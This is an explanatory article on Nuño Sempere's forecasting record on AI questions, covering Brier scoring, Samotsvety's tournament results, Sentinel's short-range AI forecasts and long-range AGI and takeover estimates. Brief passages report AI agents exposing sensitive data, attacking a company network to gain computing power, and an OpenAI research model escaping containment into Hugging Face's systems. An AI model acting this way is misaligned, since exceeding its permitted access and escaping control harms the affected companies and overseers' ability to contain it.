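# Nuño Sempere's forecasting record on AI questions

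## Who Sempere is, where he forecasts and how forecasts are scored

Nuño Sempere is a Spanish forecaster. He assigns probabilities to future events, such as an invasion, an election result or an advance in AI, and checks them against what happened. He helped start Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public tournaments, and he runs Sentinel, a team that watches the news for signs of global catastrophe. The AI forecasts he made or contributed to range from questions that closed within months to the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

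Sempere writes in his biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main message board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that he studied mathematics and philosophy, dropped out "in exasperation at the inefficiency" and picked up some development economics. In 2020 he was a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He then studied forecasting on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and did research at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he programmed Metaforecast, a search tool for predictions from many platforms. He also did a good deal of work for the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and says that work was wasted when the foundation vanished. His next project was a consultancy, Shapley Maximizers, whose profits paid for the start of Sentinel.

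His *Forecasting Newsletter* has a few thousand subscribers. It grew after one of Spain's most-read newspapers mentioned it, as Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, told his readers; he later dropped it and has since taken it up again. Essays go on his blog, Measure is Unceasing. Sempere, in *Forecasting*, an index of this work, lists a check on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for the 2010s, a post-mortem on the fall of Kabul, and a good deal on Squiggle, a language for quick probability estimates. (Squiggle left him dissatisfied enough to write his own version in C.)

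Sentinel started in 2024 and publishes a weekly brief. Its software parses millions of news items a week, large language models make a first selection, and the forecasters review what remains and assign probabilities to some of it, including AI developments. Sempere's colleagues there include an AI policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI and a superforecaster who studied medicine and public health.

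Sempere started out on two public platforms, Good Judgment Open and Foretell. Good Judgment Open belongs to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on prediction, which picks "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users. Foretell was a pilot project on technology and security policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In January 2022, CSET merged it into INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has since closed, leaving a read-only archive. Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland first competed together as Samotsvety on this platform (INFER for short), and later invited other forecasters with good records to join them.

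### From a question to a score

A platform poses a question with written terms and a deadline, such as whether the chipmaker Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm by 31 March 2022. A question resolves when the platform settles it as yes or no under those terms. The Nvidia question ended on 8 February 2022, seven weeks early, because the deal had fallen through.

Forecasting questions are resolved by their written terms, even when the result might defy common sense. One Foretell question asked how much money facial recognition companies would raise in the second half of 2020, based on data from the business database Crunchbase. A Brazilian firm that makes facial recognition software had raised R$580 million that September, enough to lift the total into the next bracket. But the question resolved to the lowest bracket because Crunchbase did not list the firm under facial recognition.

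The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

*A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, describes a second convention for questions with several possible answers, which sums the squared errors over all the answers. On a yes/no question, this counts the same error twice, so every score doubles. A forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores 0.08, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. Good Judgment Open uses this doubled scale.

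Raw Brier scores are difficult to compare because some questions are harder than others. The relative Brier score is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's score on the same questions, so a score below zero means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 60% and a forecaster says 80%. The forecaster's relative score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 if the event happens and 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 if it does not.

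Sempere has written about the weak points of these scores with Alex Lawsen, a fellow forecaster. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021), they note that Foretell added up each person's relative scores, while other contests average them. Forecasters can therefore improve their total by answering more questions, even if they know nothing and copy the crowd, provided the platform defines the crowd's score as the average of its members' scores. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and the event happens. They score 0.36 and 0.04, which averages 0.20. A third person who copies their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.16, for a relative score of −0.04 (lower is better). The copier would have gained the same amount if the event had not happened.

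The same paper contains a proof that the platform's scoring rule was not proper, meaning that a forecaster could expect a better score by stating a probability they did not believe. The trouble lies in how the rule treats time. Take a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks; otherwise it resolves no after a year. If the yes comes, those two weeks are the question's whole life and make up the entire score. If it does not come, they make up only 2/52 of it. For a forecaster who states *p* during the two weeks and zero afterwards, the expected score is

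0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

and this is lowest when *p* is about 74%. The honest answer, 10%, does worse.

Forecasters noticed this. Sempere and Lawsen quote Yagudin, Sempere's teammate, on a question about whether Apple, Amazon or Facebook would face an antitrust suit. Yagudin said that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no could only come years later, when he would probably not care about his Foretell predictions. In a footnote, the co-author on Yagudin's team, who must be Sempere, says he does not share that "amoral maximizing perspective" "to such an extent", which leaves open that he shared it somewhat. INFER totals therefore reflect forecasting skill plus an unknown amount of skill at exploiting the scoring rule. However, rival teams were scored under the same rule, so it is unlikely to explain a large lead.

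### Pooling several forecasts

Samotsvety usually publishes an aggregate, which is one probability computed from several people's forecasts, typically by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one member says 10% (odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111) and another says 50% (odds of 1 to 1, or 1), the geometric mean is the square root of 0.111 × 1, which is 0.333. Those are odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. The plain average would be 30%. The results differ because the geometric mean of odds gives more weight to confident forecasts near 0% or 100%.

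That pull can be strong. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters, five of them from the group, estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. Their answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts (one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). Excluding the highest and lowest answers raised the aggregate almost eightfold, from 3.1 to 24 micromorts, and Samotsvety (2022) chose 24 as its forecast.

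### The record on INFER and Good Judgment Open

Samotsvety finished first in both of INFER's opening seasons. The team totals below come from two versions of Samotsvety's own track-record page. The earlier figures are from September 2022, and the page with the later ones has member profiles dated between May 2023 and April 2024. The professional forecasters were a selected group, and the platform began offering them $200 a month each in 2021.

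| Season | Date of figures | Samotsvety | Second-placed team | Professionals | Gap to second | Ratio to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | both versions | −0.912 | −0.062 | none given | 0.850 | 14.7 |
| 2021 | September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 | 1.391 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 2023–24 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 2.370 | 3.7 |

The 2021 totals probably moved because questions from that season were still resolving. Sempere himself came fifth of 646 in the first season, as he reported in *Forecasting Newsletter March 2021* (2021), and second in the next. He was fourth on the all-time list on 15 September 2022 and second on 3 February 2024.

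In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 14 March 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Samotsvety had won "by an absolutely obscene margin" and was "around twice as good as the next-best team" in relative Brier score. This praise is often repeated, including on Samotsvety's home page and in Sempere's biography. But Alexander put "around twice as good" in quotation marks, and the words nearly match a caption on the group's own page in September 2022, "a bit more than twice as good", so he seems to have been repeating Samotsvety's description of itself.

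"Twice" fits only one row of the table, and none of the three ratios means much, because they depend on how well the crowd did. Suppose two teams have average Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.17 on the same questions. If the crowd scored 0.19, their relative scores are −0.04 and −0.02, and the first team is "twice as good". If the crowd scored 0.175, their relative scores are −0.025 and −0.005, and the first team is "five times as good" with the same forecasts. The gap between the teams is 0.02 in both cases. The ratio is meaningless when one team did worse than the crowd, as the professionals did in the September 2022 figures. Gaps are therefore safer to compare, and every gap in the table favours Samotsvety.

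Even the gaps are totals, though, so they depend on how many questions people answered. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to score −0.05 or lower per question. At −0.05 per question, a forecaster would reach −3.259 after about 65 questions. A single good forecast can also change a total a lot. In the records RAND now holds, Lifland scored −0.188 on the Nvidia question alone, three times the second-placed team's total for all of 2020.

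Sempere's individual record on Good Judgment Open shows a real but not enormous advantage over the median. On 27 May 2023 his Brier score there was 0.206, against a median of 0.29. Eight months earlier the figures were 0.209 and 0.294, so his advantage was steady. The site uses a doubled scale, on which always saying 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5 rather than the usual 0.25. Halved, his May 2023 score is 0.103 and the median is 0.145. On yes/no questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster (one whose 88% forecasts come true 88% of the time) would get about 0.103 by always saying 88% or 12%, and about 0.145 by always saying 82% or 18%.

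His score is 0.71 times the median, the fourth-best ratio among the twelve members for whom the group gives one. The ratios range from 0.63 to 0.82. This kind of ratio is less arbitrary than Alexander's, since a Brier score of zero means perfect foresight, but it still depends on which questions a person picks. The medians listed beside the members' names vary from 0.246 to 0.372. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay that uses Good Judgment Open as its example, concludes that essentially every way of keeping score distorts behaviour, invites gaming or is hard to interpret.

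Despite these complaints, Sempere's record is decent evidence of skill, mostly because he did well on two platforms with different users over several years. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) treats forecasting skill as strong relative performance that holds up across many questions, since luck matters less as questions accumulate. By that standard, the group's fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, in September 2022 is weak evidence because it came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

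When Samotsvety (2023) published forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability), it warned that its track record came mostly from geopolitics and technology questions that resolve within 12 months. Forecasters find out within a year where they went wrong on such questions and can adjust, which nobody has yet been able to do with a forecast for 2050. Skill at short-term questions may well carry over to long-term ones, but the scores in the table can't show whether it does.

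### Whose forecast is it?

Sempere's name appears beside many probabilities that are not his own. For example, one step in the London estimate was the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London if NATO and Russia had a nuclear exchange. Sempere entered the group's figure, 16%, in his published model and added a comment in the code that he was "personally at 0.05". Reading the 16% as his view would overstate his estimate by a factor of about three. The headline aggregate left out the extremes, so it did not include his 5%, which was the group's lowest answer on that step.

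Usually there is no such comment. The AGI forecasts of January 2023 appear as eight anonymous rows, whose answers for 2030 range from 20% to 40%. Samotsvety thanked ten people, including Sempere, for "contributing to the discussion and/or submitting forecasts", so it is unclear whether any of the eight rows is his. Attribution is less of a problem for INFER, where the totals are a team's work but the individual placings are his.

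Sempere leads Sentinel and answers for what it publishes, but he may not personally agree with every probability it gives. The result of a Sentinel forecast or a Samotsvety aggregate counts for or against the group that produced it. How much credit or blame Sempere deserves is unknown unless he also gave his own probability.

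## Short-range AI forecasts and how they resolved

Sentinel's weekly briefs include AI forecasts with deadlines a few months or a year away. These are easier to check than a forecast for 2100, though many have not resolved yet.

### How Sentinel makes a forecast

Sentinel's forecasters turn some news into forecasting questions. In March 2026, for example, they discussed an AI agent at Meta that had reportedly shown sensitive data to people who had no permission to see it, and a security researcher's account of an agent that attacked other parts of a Californian company's network to get more computing power. Prompted by these reports, they estimated a 5% chance, with a range of 3% to 7%, that a loss-of-control incident would cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026 (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*).

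Sempere signs Sentinel's briefs, but the team makes the forecasts. One reader told Sentinel that "forecasters estimate" sounded like it might refer to prediction markets, and that it was unclear whether the range ran from the lowest forecast to the highest or covered only the middle half. It probably runs from lowest to highest, because in April 2026 Sentinel gave a 2% chance of a US civil war under certain conditions, with a range of 0.5% to 7%, and mentioned that one forecaster was at 7%.

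On 20 April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes that the company restricted access to it. The forecasters cited three email worms from the early 2000s, MyDoom, Klez and Sobig, as precedents for damage on that scale. Three in about 25 years is 12% a year, so 14% would add very little for AI. But the three came close together, and if no later attack has reached $15 billion, a starting rate based on the last two decades would be much lower, making 14% a large increase.

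The published figures also contain errors. On 6 April 2026, Sentinel gave 2039 as its median date for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A week later, Sempere corrected this to 2031.

### The forecasts

The table lists team-aggregate AI forecasts from a sample of Sentinel's briefs. It omits Sempere's own forecasts on Metaculus and INFER and any bets he has made, so it is better evidence of his team's record than of his own.

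| Date | Question | Probability (range) | Deadline | Outcome at 5 December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Piracy case against Anthropic reaches a jury trial | 68% | none | No | 0.462 |
| July 2025 | $1.5 billion in damages, if Anthropic loses a trial | 56% | none | Void | – |
| July 2025 | Trial puts Anthropic out of business | 1.1% | end of 2026 | No | 0.000 |
| August 2025 | Meta has the most capable AI internally | 8% (5–18%) | 31 December 2025 | Very probably no | 0.006 if no |
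| September 2025 | US and China agree on AI regulations | 1.3% | end of 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| 8 December 2025 | Company at the top of Epoch's index | Google 42%, OpenAI 35%, Anthropic 8%, others 13% | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| 8 December 2025 | Humanoid robot reported in combat | 21% (10–35%) | end of 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| 22 December 2025 | Major AI lab goes public | 44% (39–50%) | end of 2026 | Yes | 0.314 |
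| 19 January 2026 | Elon Musk wins at least $40 billion from OpenAI | 31% (15–40%) | none | Not scored | – |
| 23 March 2026 | Loss-of-control incident costs over $100 million | 5% (3–7%) | end of 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| 30 March 2026 | AI produces a "solid result" on Epoch's open maths problems | 67% (55–85%) | end of 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| 6 April 2026 | Two senators from each party cosponsor an AI bill that mentions extinction risk | 39% (15–60%) | 20 January 2029 | Not yet due | – |
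| 6 April 2026 | The same, for a bill that mentions widespread job loss | 61% (35–80%) | 20 January 2029 | Not yet due | – |
| 20 April 2026 | Cyberattack costs over $15 billion | 14% (5–25%) | 20 April 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| 20 April 2026 | Cyberattack knocks 27% off the S&P 500 within ten trading days | 1.6% (1–3.5%) | 20 April 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| May 2026 | US regulates the release of all new frontier models | 32% | 3 November 2026 | Disputable | 0.102 if no, 0.462 if yes |
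| Mid-2026 | Chinese model scores 160 or more on Epoch's index | 73% (65–80%) | March 2027 | Not yet due | – |

The Musk forecast has no deadline, and appeals could keep the case going long after a verdict. Other forecasts can't be scored because they give no probability. In March 2026, the team predicted that 51% of Americans would tell the pollster Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In November 2025, Sentinel (2026) called it "likely" that Google's Gemini 3 would be in wide use by the end of the year. Google released it within two weeks.

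### The Anthropic piracy case

In July 2025 Anthropic was facing a lawsuit over pirated books. Sentinel gave a 68% chance that the case would reach a jury and a 56% chance of $1.5 billion in damages if Anthropic then lost. It gave a 1.1% chance that the trial would drive the company out of business by the end of 2026.

The case never reached a jury because Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement became final in July 2026 (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, November 2026). The 68% forecast therefore scores (0.68 − 0)² = 0.462.

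Sentinel's 56% forecast is void because it applied only to damages after a lost trial, and there was no trial. Sentinel did name the exact sum Anthropic ended up paying, but counting the settlement as a yes would reward it for an outcome that its 68% forecast implied was less likely. The trial also could not have ruined Anthropic, an outcome Sentinel put at 1.1%, because it never took place.

The 68% looks too high even without hindsight. Few US civil cases reach a jury, and if Anthropic was more likely than not to owe $1.5 billion after a defeat, it had a strong reason to settle first.

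### The average score

The other forecast with a clear outcome was the 44% chance Sentinel's forecasters gave that a major AI lab would go public in 2026. Anthropic did so on 19 November, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If the range of 39% to 50% runs from the lowest forecast to the highest, no forecaster on the team thought a listing more likely than not, and none scored better than a forecast of 50% would have.

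The team's three forecasts with clear outcomes have an average Brier score of 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Even that average overstates the team's skill, because almost anyone would have scored close to zero on whether the lawsuit would destroy Anthropic. Without that question, the average is 0.388.

That is a poor score, but two forecasts are very little evidence. If Sentinel's probabilities were right and the two questions were independent, there would be about a 14% chance (0.32 × 0.44) of both resolving against it. They may not be independent, since both concern Anthropic and settling a large lawsuit probably made it easier for the company to go public.

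A market price from the same day would be a fairer comparison than 50%. Sentinel sometimes prints one beside its own figure, as Sentinel (2025) did for a ceasefire in Ukraine, but it published the AI forecasts in the table without one. The closest available comparison with the markets concerns Iran. On 12 January 2026, Sentinel gave a 59% chance of a US strike on Iranian territory by the end of March, and noted that some readers, including "sharp prediction market traders", found its Iran probabilities too high. It lowered its forecast to 34% a week later and raised it to 66% the week after. The US was at war with Iran by the beginning of March, so the traders were wrong about the strike and Sentinel would have scored better by staying at 59%. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.240, but they all concern one event, so they are closer to one test than three.

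### Two unclear outcomes

Sentinel gave Meta an 8% chance of having the most capable general-purpose AI internally on 31 December 2025. On a similar question in March, it had given OpenAI a 40% chance of being in the lead. Outsiders cannot settle such questions, because AI companies do not publish what their unreleased models can do. Public evidence suggested that Meta was not in the lead, though. That December, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle longer software and reasoning tasks than any other model it had measured. Counting Meta as a no lowers the average of the clear outcomes from 0.259 to 0.196.

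In May 2026, the news digest X-Risk Daily reported that Sentinel gave a 32% chance that the US federal government would regulate the release of all new frontier models by 3 November, through an executive order or legislation. The digest added that legal experts doubted whether the president could require vetting of new models without Congress.

The government did intervene in some releases. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, it asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Both companies were later able to release their models. The forecast required a rule for all new frontier models, and these interventions covered only particular releases, so the answer is no unless a broader rule followed before 3 November. A generous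 judge might still count the interventions as regulation, since the government was deciding who could use the most advanced models and when.

With the Meta question included, the average would fall to 0.177 if the regulation question resolved no and rise to 0.249 if it resolved yes. The average therefore ranges from 0.18 to 0.39, depending on which questions are included and how a judge reads one of them. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists 108 issues by June 2026. A handful of forecasts from a fraction of those issues is not enough to show whether Sentinel is good at AI questions.

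### Why the average will probably improve

The timing of resolutions also makes Sentinel look worse than it may be. A question such as "will a major AI lab go public in 2026?" can resolve yes at any time during the year but can resolve no only at the end. Anyone who scores the forecasts in early December will therefore count the unlikely events that have happened but leave out those that haven't.

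Four more yes/no questions in the table are due on 31 December. They concern a US–China agreement, given a 1.3% chance in Sentinel's *EU may shoot down Russian jets next*, the humanoid robot, the loss-of-control incident and the maths problems. If the maths question resolves yes and the rest resolve no, the average score over seven questions will improve to 0.133, mostly because unlikely events were given low probabilities.

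The maths question depends on a list of problems kept by the research group Epoch AI. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI to solve one of them, which Epoch had classed as "moderately interesting". The next class up is "solid result". A yes looks likely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics since then, but only problems on Epoch's list count.

The answer to the loss-of-control question could depend on how people add up the damage. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model escaped containment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is clearly the kind of incident the forecasters had in mind, but it is less clear whether it caused $100 million in damage, and the published question does not specify whether investigations and lost business count.

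### Who leads, and how far behind China is

Sentinel's worst result of the year may come from its forecast of which company would top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, at the end of 2026. On 8 December 2025 its forecasters gave Google 42%, OpenAI 35% and Anthropic only 8%. They called these odds "relatively casual", and at least one of them seems to have gone as high as 30% for Anthropic.

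Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with a record score of 174, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Six days later, Epoch rated OpenAI's newest model roughly equal to Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

With the summed squared errors halved to fit the usual scale, Sentinel would score 0.581 if Anthropic finishes first and 0.311 if OpenAI does. A forecast of 25% for each of the four options would score 0.375 either way, so Sentinel will beat it only if OpenAI edges ahead or Google retakes the lead. Noise could decide the result, since the 90% intervals Epoch AI gives with its scores were about three to five points wide for several earlier leaders.

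In mid-2026 Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the same index, about the level of Anthropic's Fable, by March 2027. A reader asked how this fitted with the team's April forecast of an open-source model as capable as Mythos around 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sempere replied that the two seemed "pretty consistent", since Mythos and Fable were at a similar level.

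The arithmetic supports him. If the April forecast left a 50% chance that no such model would exist by mid-December 2026, and that chance falls by the same proportion each month to reach 5% at the end of May 2028, it would be about one in three by March 2027. The chance that such a model exists by then would be about two in three. That is close to 73%, although one question is about Chinese models and the other about open-source models, which overlap only partly.

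In that exchange, Sempere also said that he himself thought Chinese developers would reach this level if current trends continued, but that they might not be able to get enough chips.

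## Forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe

Samotsvety published long-range AI forecasts in September 2022, January 2023 and October 2024. Sempere took part in all three, and in 2023 he also gave two numbers of his own. The questions and definitions changed between sets, so the figures do not form a single series.

| Date | Question | Who | Probability | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | AGI within 20 years | 11 forecasters | 32% | 10–70% |
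| September 2022 | AGI by 2100 | 11 forecasters | 73% | 45–80% |
| September 2022 | Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 11 forecasters | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 11 forecasters | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 11 forecasters | 38% | 4–98% |
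| January 2023 | AGI by 2030 | 8 forecasters | 31% | 20–40% |
| January 2023 | AGI by 2050 | 8 forecasters | 63% | 44–75% |
| January 2023 | AGI by 2100 | 8 forecasters | 81% | 67–93% |
| 2023 | APS-AI possible and affordable by 2070 | Sempere | about 40% | – |
| 2023 | Doom | Sempere | about 10% | – |
| October 2024 | AI causes over a million deaths in one year, within ten years | 6 forecasters | 9.7% | 1–40% |

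### September 2022: a 25% chance of takeover

Eli Lifland ran the first survey. He took two questions from his review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the ethics of the long-term future, and the FTX Foundation asked for the other three. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest answers before aggregating the rest. Samotsvety thanked Sempere and nine others for making forecasts, so Sempere's answers were among those of the eleven forecasters, including Lifland. The group did not publish individual answers.

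The FTX Foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour would. Transformative AI (TAI) is a similar idea, AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, yet the group gave TAI an 81% chance by 2100 and AGI only 73%. The forecasts probably differ because the TAI question excluded worlds where some other catastrophe comes first. If the two definitions are equivalent, the figures imply about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe (0.73 / 0.81 = 0.90).

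The takeover question also excluded worlds where a catastrophe comes before APS-AI, the advanced, planning, strategically aware systems described in a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed that report, and about five had some expertise in AI. Their answers on takeover still ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a factor of about 350 in odds, so the 25% aggregate hides a lot of disagreement.

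Lifland worried that a group with many effective altruists might share a bias, so he calculated separate aggregates for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. They gave AI takeover a 14% chance, compared with 25% for the full group, and catastrophe after AGI a 23% chance, compared with 38%. They were slightly more confident than the full group that AGI and TAI would arrive by 2100, giving AGI 77% and TAI 86%.

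### January 2023: AGI gets closer

Epoch AI then requested an update for a review of AI timelines, and the group met on 21 January 2023. This time AGI meant a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges try hard to unmask the machine, and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. The AI would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety told its forecasters to read this definition "in spirit", to avoid arguments about edge cases.

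The eight forecasters gave AGI an average probability of 31% by 2030. Their average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026, and their average date for a 50% chance was 2041. Two sceptics made the 50% average later by answering 2050 and 2060, while the other six all gave dates before 2040. The average date for a 90% chance was 2164, but this covers only six forecasters, because the other two thought that a catastrophe might well prevent AGI from ever being developed.

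Other writers, including 80,000 Hours in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, often give the 2030 forecast as 28%. That figure comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Its staff trusted Samotsvety's forecast more than the four other judgement-based forecasts they reviewed. Samotsvety's forecast was close to the 2039 median on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and much earlier than the 2059 median from a 2022 survey of AI researchers.

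Samotsvety described its 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates the change. The group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, and four months later its new forecast implied about 50% by the same date, more than doubling the odds.

The group gave several reasons. It had spent more time on the arguments and on using the latest systems, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. It had also come to rely less on methods that estimate how soon success is likely by treating each past year of AI research as a failed attempt, and more on thinking directly about AI progress year by year, including the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan.

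Epoch AI thought this change of method was a large factor, and its figures make that plausible. The best-known model based on failed attempts gave an 11% chance of advanced AI by 2050, while a model based on the brain's computing power gave 47%. A forecaster who moved half their weight from the first model to the second would raise their 2050 forecast by 18 percentage points, about as much as Samotsvety's rose.

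The new definition could have pushed the forecast either way. Under the 2022 definition AI had to transform the world, which takes customers, investment and permission as well as a capable model. The 2023 definition only required a system that could pass the test, and that might exist years earlier. On the other hand, Sempere thought the test could come late. In a post dated the day of the meeting, Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, argued that an AI might have a huge economic impact and still give itself away through some quirk, such as bland speech or trouble with certain jokes. (The title refers to the test for androids in the film *Blade Runner*.)

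Forecasters who read the definition "in spirit" may have ignored both points and based their forecasts on their own idea of AGI. The definition therefore probably explains less of the rise than the change of method does. This is partly guesswork, because nobody asked the same people both questions at the same time, and there were three fewer forecasters than in 2022.

### Sempere's own numbers

In 2023 Sempere put the probability that APS-AI would be possible and financially feasible by 2070 at around 40%, and the probability of doom at around 10%. He added that the difference between his estimates and higher ones did not matter much in practice.

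The January 2023 aggregate implies about a 70% chance of AGI by 2070, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100. Different definitions could in principle explain the whole 30-point gap. A machine might keep up with an expert in conversation but be poor at carrying out long plans, or cost too much to run. Sempere also spelled out APS as "advanced-power-seeking", whereas Carlsmith's term is "advanced, planning, strategically aware". If Sempere meant that literally, he was forecasting a narrower kind of system.

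Even the most sceptical of the eight anonymous forecasters in the table gave AGI a 44% chance by 2050, higher than the probability Sempere gave APS-AI by 2070. His post says he had recently been forecasting on the Turing test question, so one of the rows may be his. If so, he must have thought APS-AI much less likely than AGI, or changed his mind quickly. Otherwise, he may have been more sceptical than all eight.

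His argument about quirks suggests that he and the group really disagree. If an AI could transform the economy long before it passed the test, he should have given the test, read literally, a later date than APS-AI, and the true gap would be larger than 30 points. Definitions probably explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

Sempere put the probability of doom at 10%, while the group put the probability of takeover by 2100 at 25%. He gave no deadline for doom but probably meant the same 2070 date. Moving the group's deadline to 2070 would lower its figure to about 22%, if takeovers happen roughly in step with the arrival of AGI. Counting the chance of an earlier catastrophe would lower it further, to about 19%. Differences in wording therefore account for perhaps six of the fifteen percentage points between the two forecasts.

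Most of the remaining difference seems to come from timelines. Sempere gave APS-AI a 40% chance of becoming feasible and doom a 10% chance, which implies about a 25% chance of doom if APS-AI became feasible. The group gave transformative AI an 81% chance and doom a 25% chance, which implies about a 31% chance of doom if transformative AI arrived. Sempere was nearly as worried as his colleagues about what advanced AI would do, but much less sure that it was coming.

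### October 2024: a million deaths

The next forecast covered catastrophes short of human extinction. Seven forecasters estimated the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They put war at 23%, a natural pandemic at 22% and AI at 10% (9.7% before rounding).

Sempere wrote up the results and confirmed that he was one of seven forecasters who gave probabilities, along with Lifland, Jonathan Mann, Jack Chen, Vidur Kapur, Chinmay Ingalavi and Tolga Bilge. Only six people answered the AI question, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, so the combined forecast of 9.7% may not include his view. A plain average would have been 17%, because it gives less weight to the two very low answers.

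The comments published with the forecast suggest how two people reached their answers. One gave superintelligence a 40% chance within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% with it and 20% without it. Together these imply a 40% chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). The other varied between 0.2% and 20% depending on mood, and joked about taking the geometric average, which is 2%.

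The forecaster who gave 40% counted wars fought with AI. According to Samotsvety, an event that fitted several categories would count in all of them, so a world war with an AI-designed biological weapon would count as AI, war and biological weapons. But one participant was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category. Some of the spread from 1% to 40% may come from different readings of the question.

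### April 2026: Sempere on 2040

Sempere gave no probabilities in his more recent discussion of the long run. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026), an issue of his newsletter, he complained that people spend too much time on whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2030. He found it easier to ask what 2040 will be "at least as wacky as", because one can assume that existing technology will spread.

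Sempere wrote that by 2040 language models will automate a big chunk of today's intellectual work. He also expected robotic helpers and strong pressure to use them in Europe, where populations are ageing. He was less sure about politics. He thought that if AI concentrates wealth, the result would be either redistribution or a break in the political order, but he did not say which was more likely.

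These remarks are hard to compare with his 40% for APS-AI by 2070, because they set a minimum and AI could automate a good deal of office work without being able to plan strategically. Still, he sounded much more confident about rapid change than in 2023, when he wrote that he did not think AGI was particularly likely soon. If he also agrees with Sentinel's median date of 2031 for AI far better than any human, he has abandoned the 40%. Nobody can score the 2040 remarks, because "a big chunk" has no threshold.

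### Has AGI arrived under the 2023 definition?

Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, well above Samotsvety's threshold of half the judges.

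The judges and the human participants were students and paid online volunteers, with no experts to help them. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled the judges 23% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that GPT-4.5 managed only 36% without the persona, and also reports a replication with 15-minute chats. Bergen said there that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

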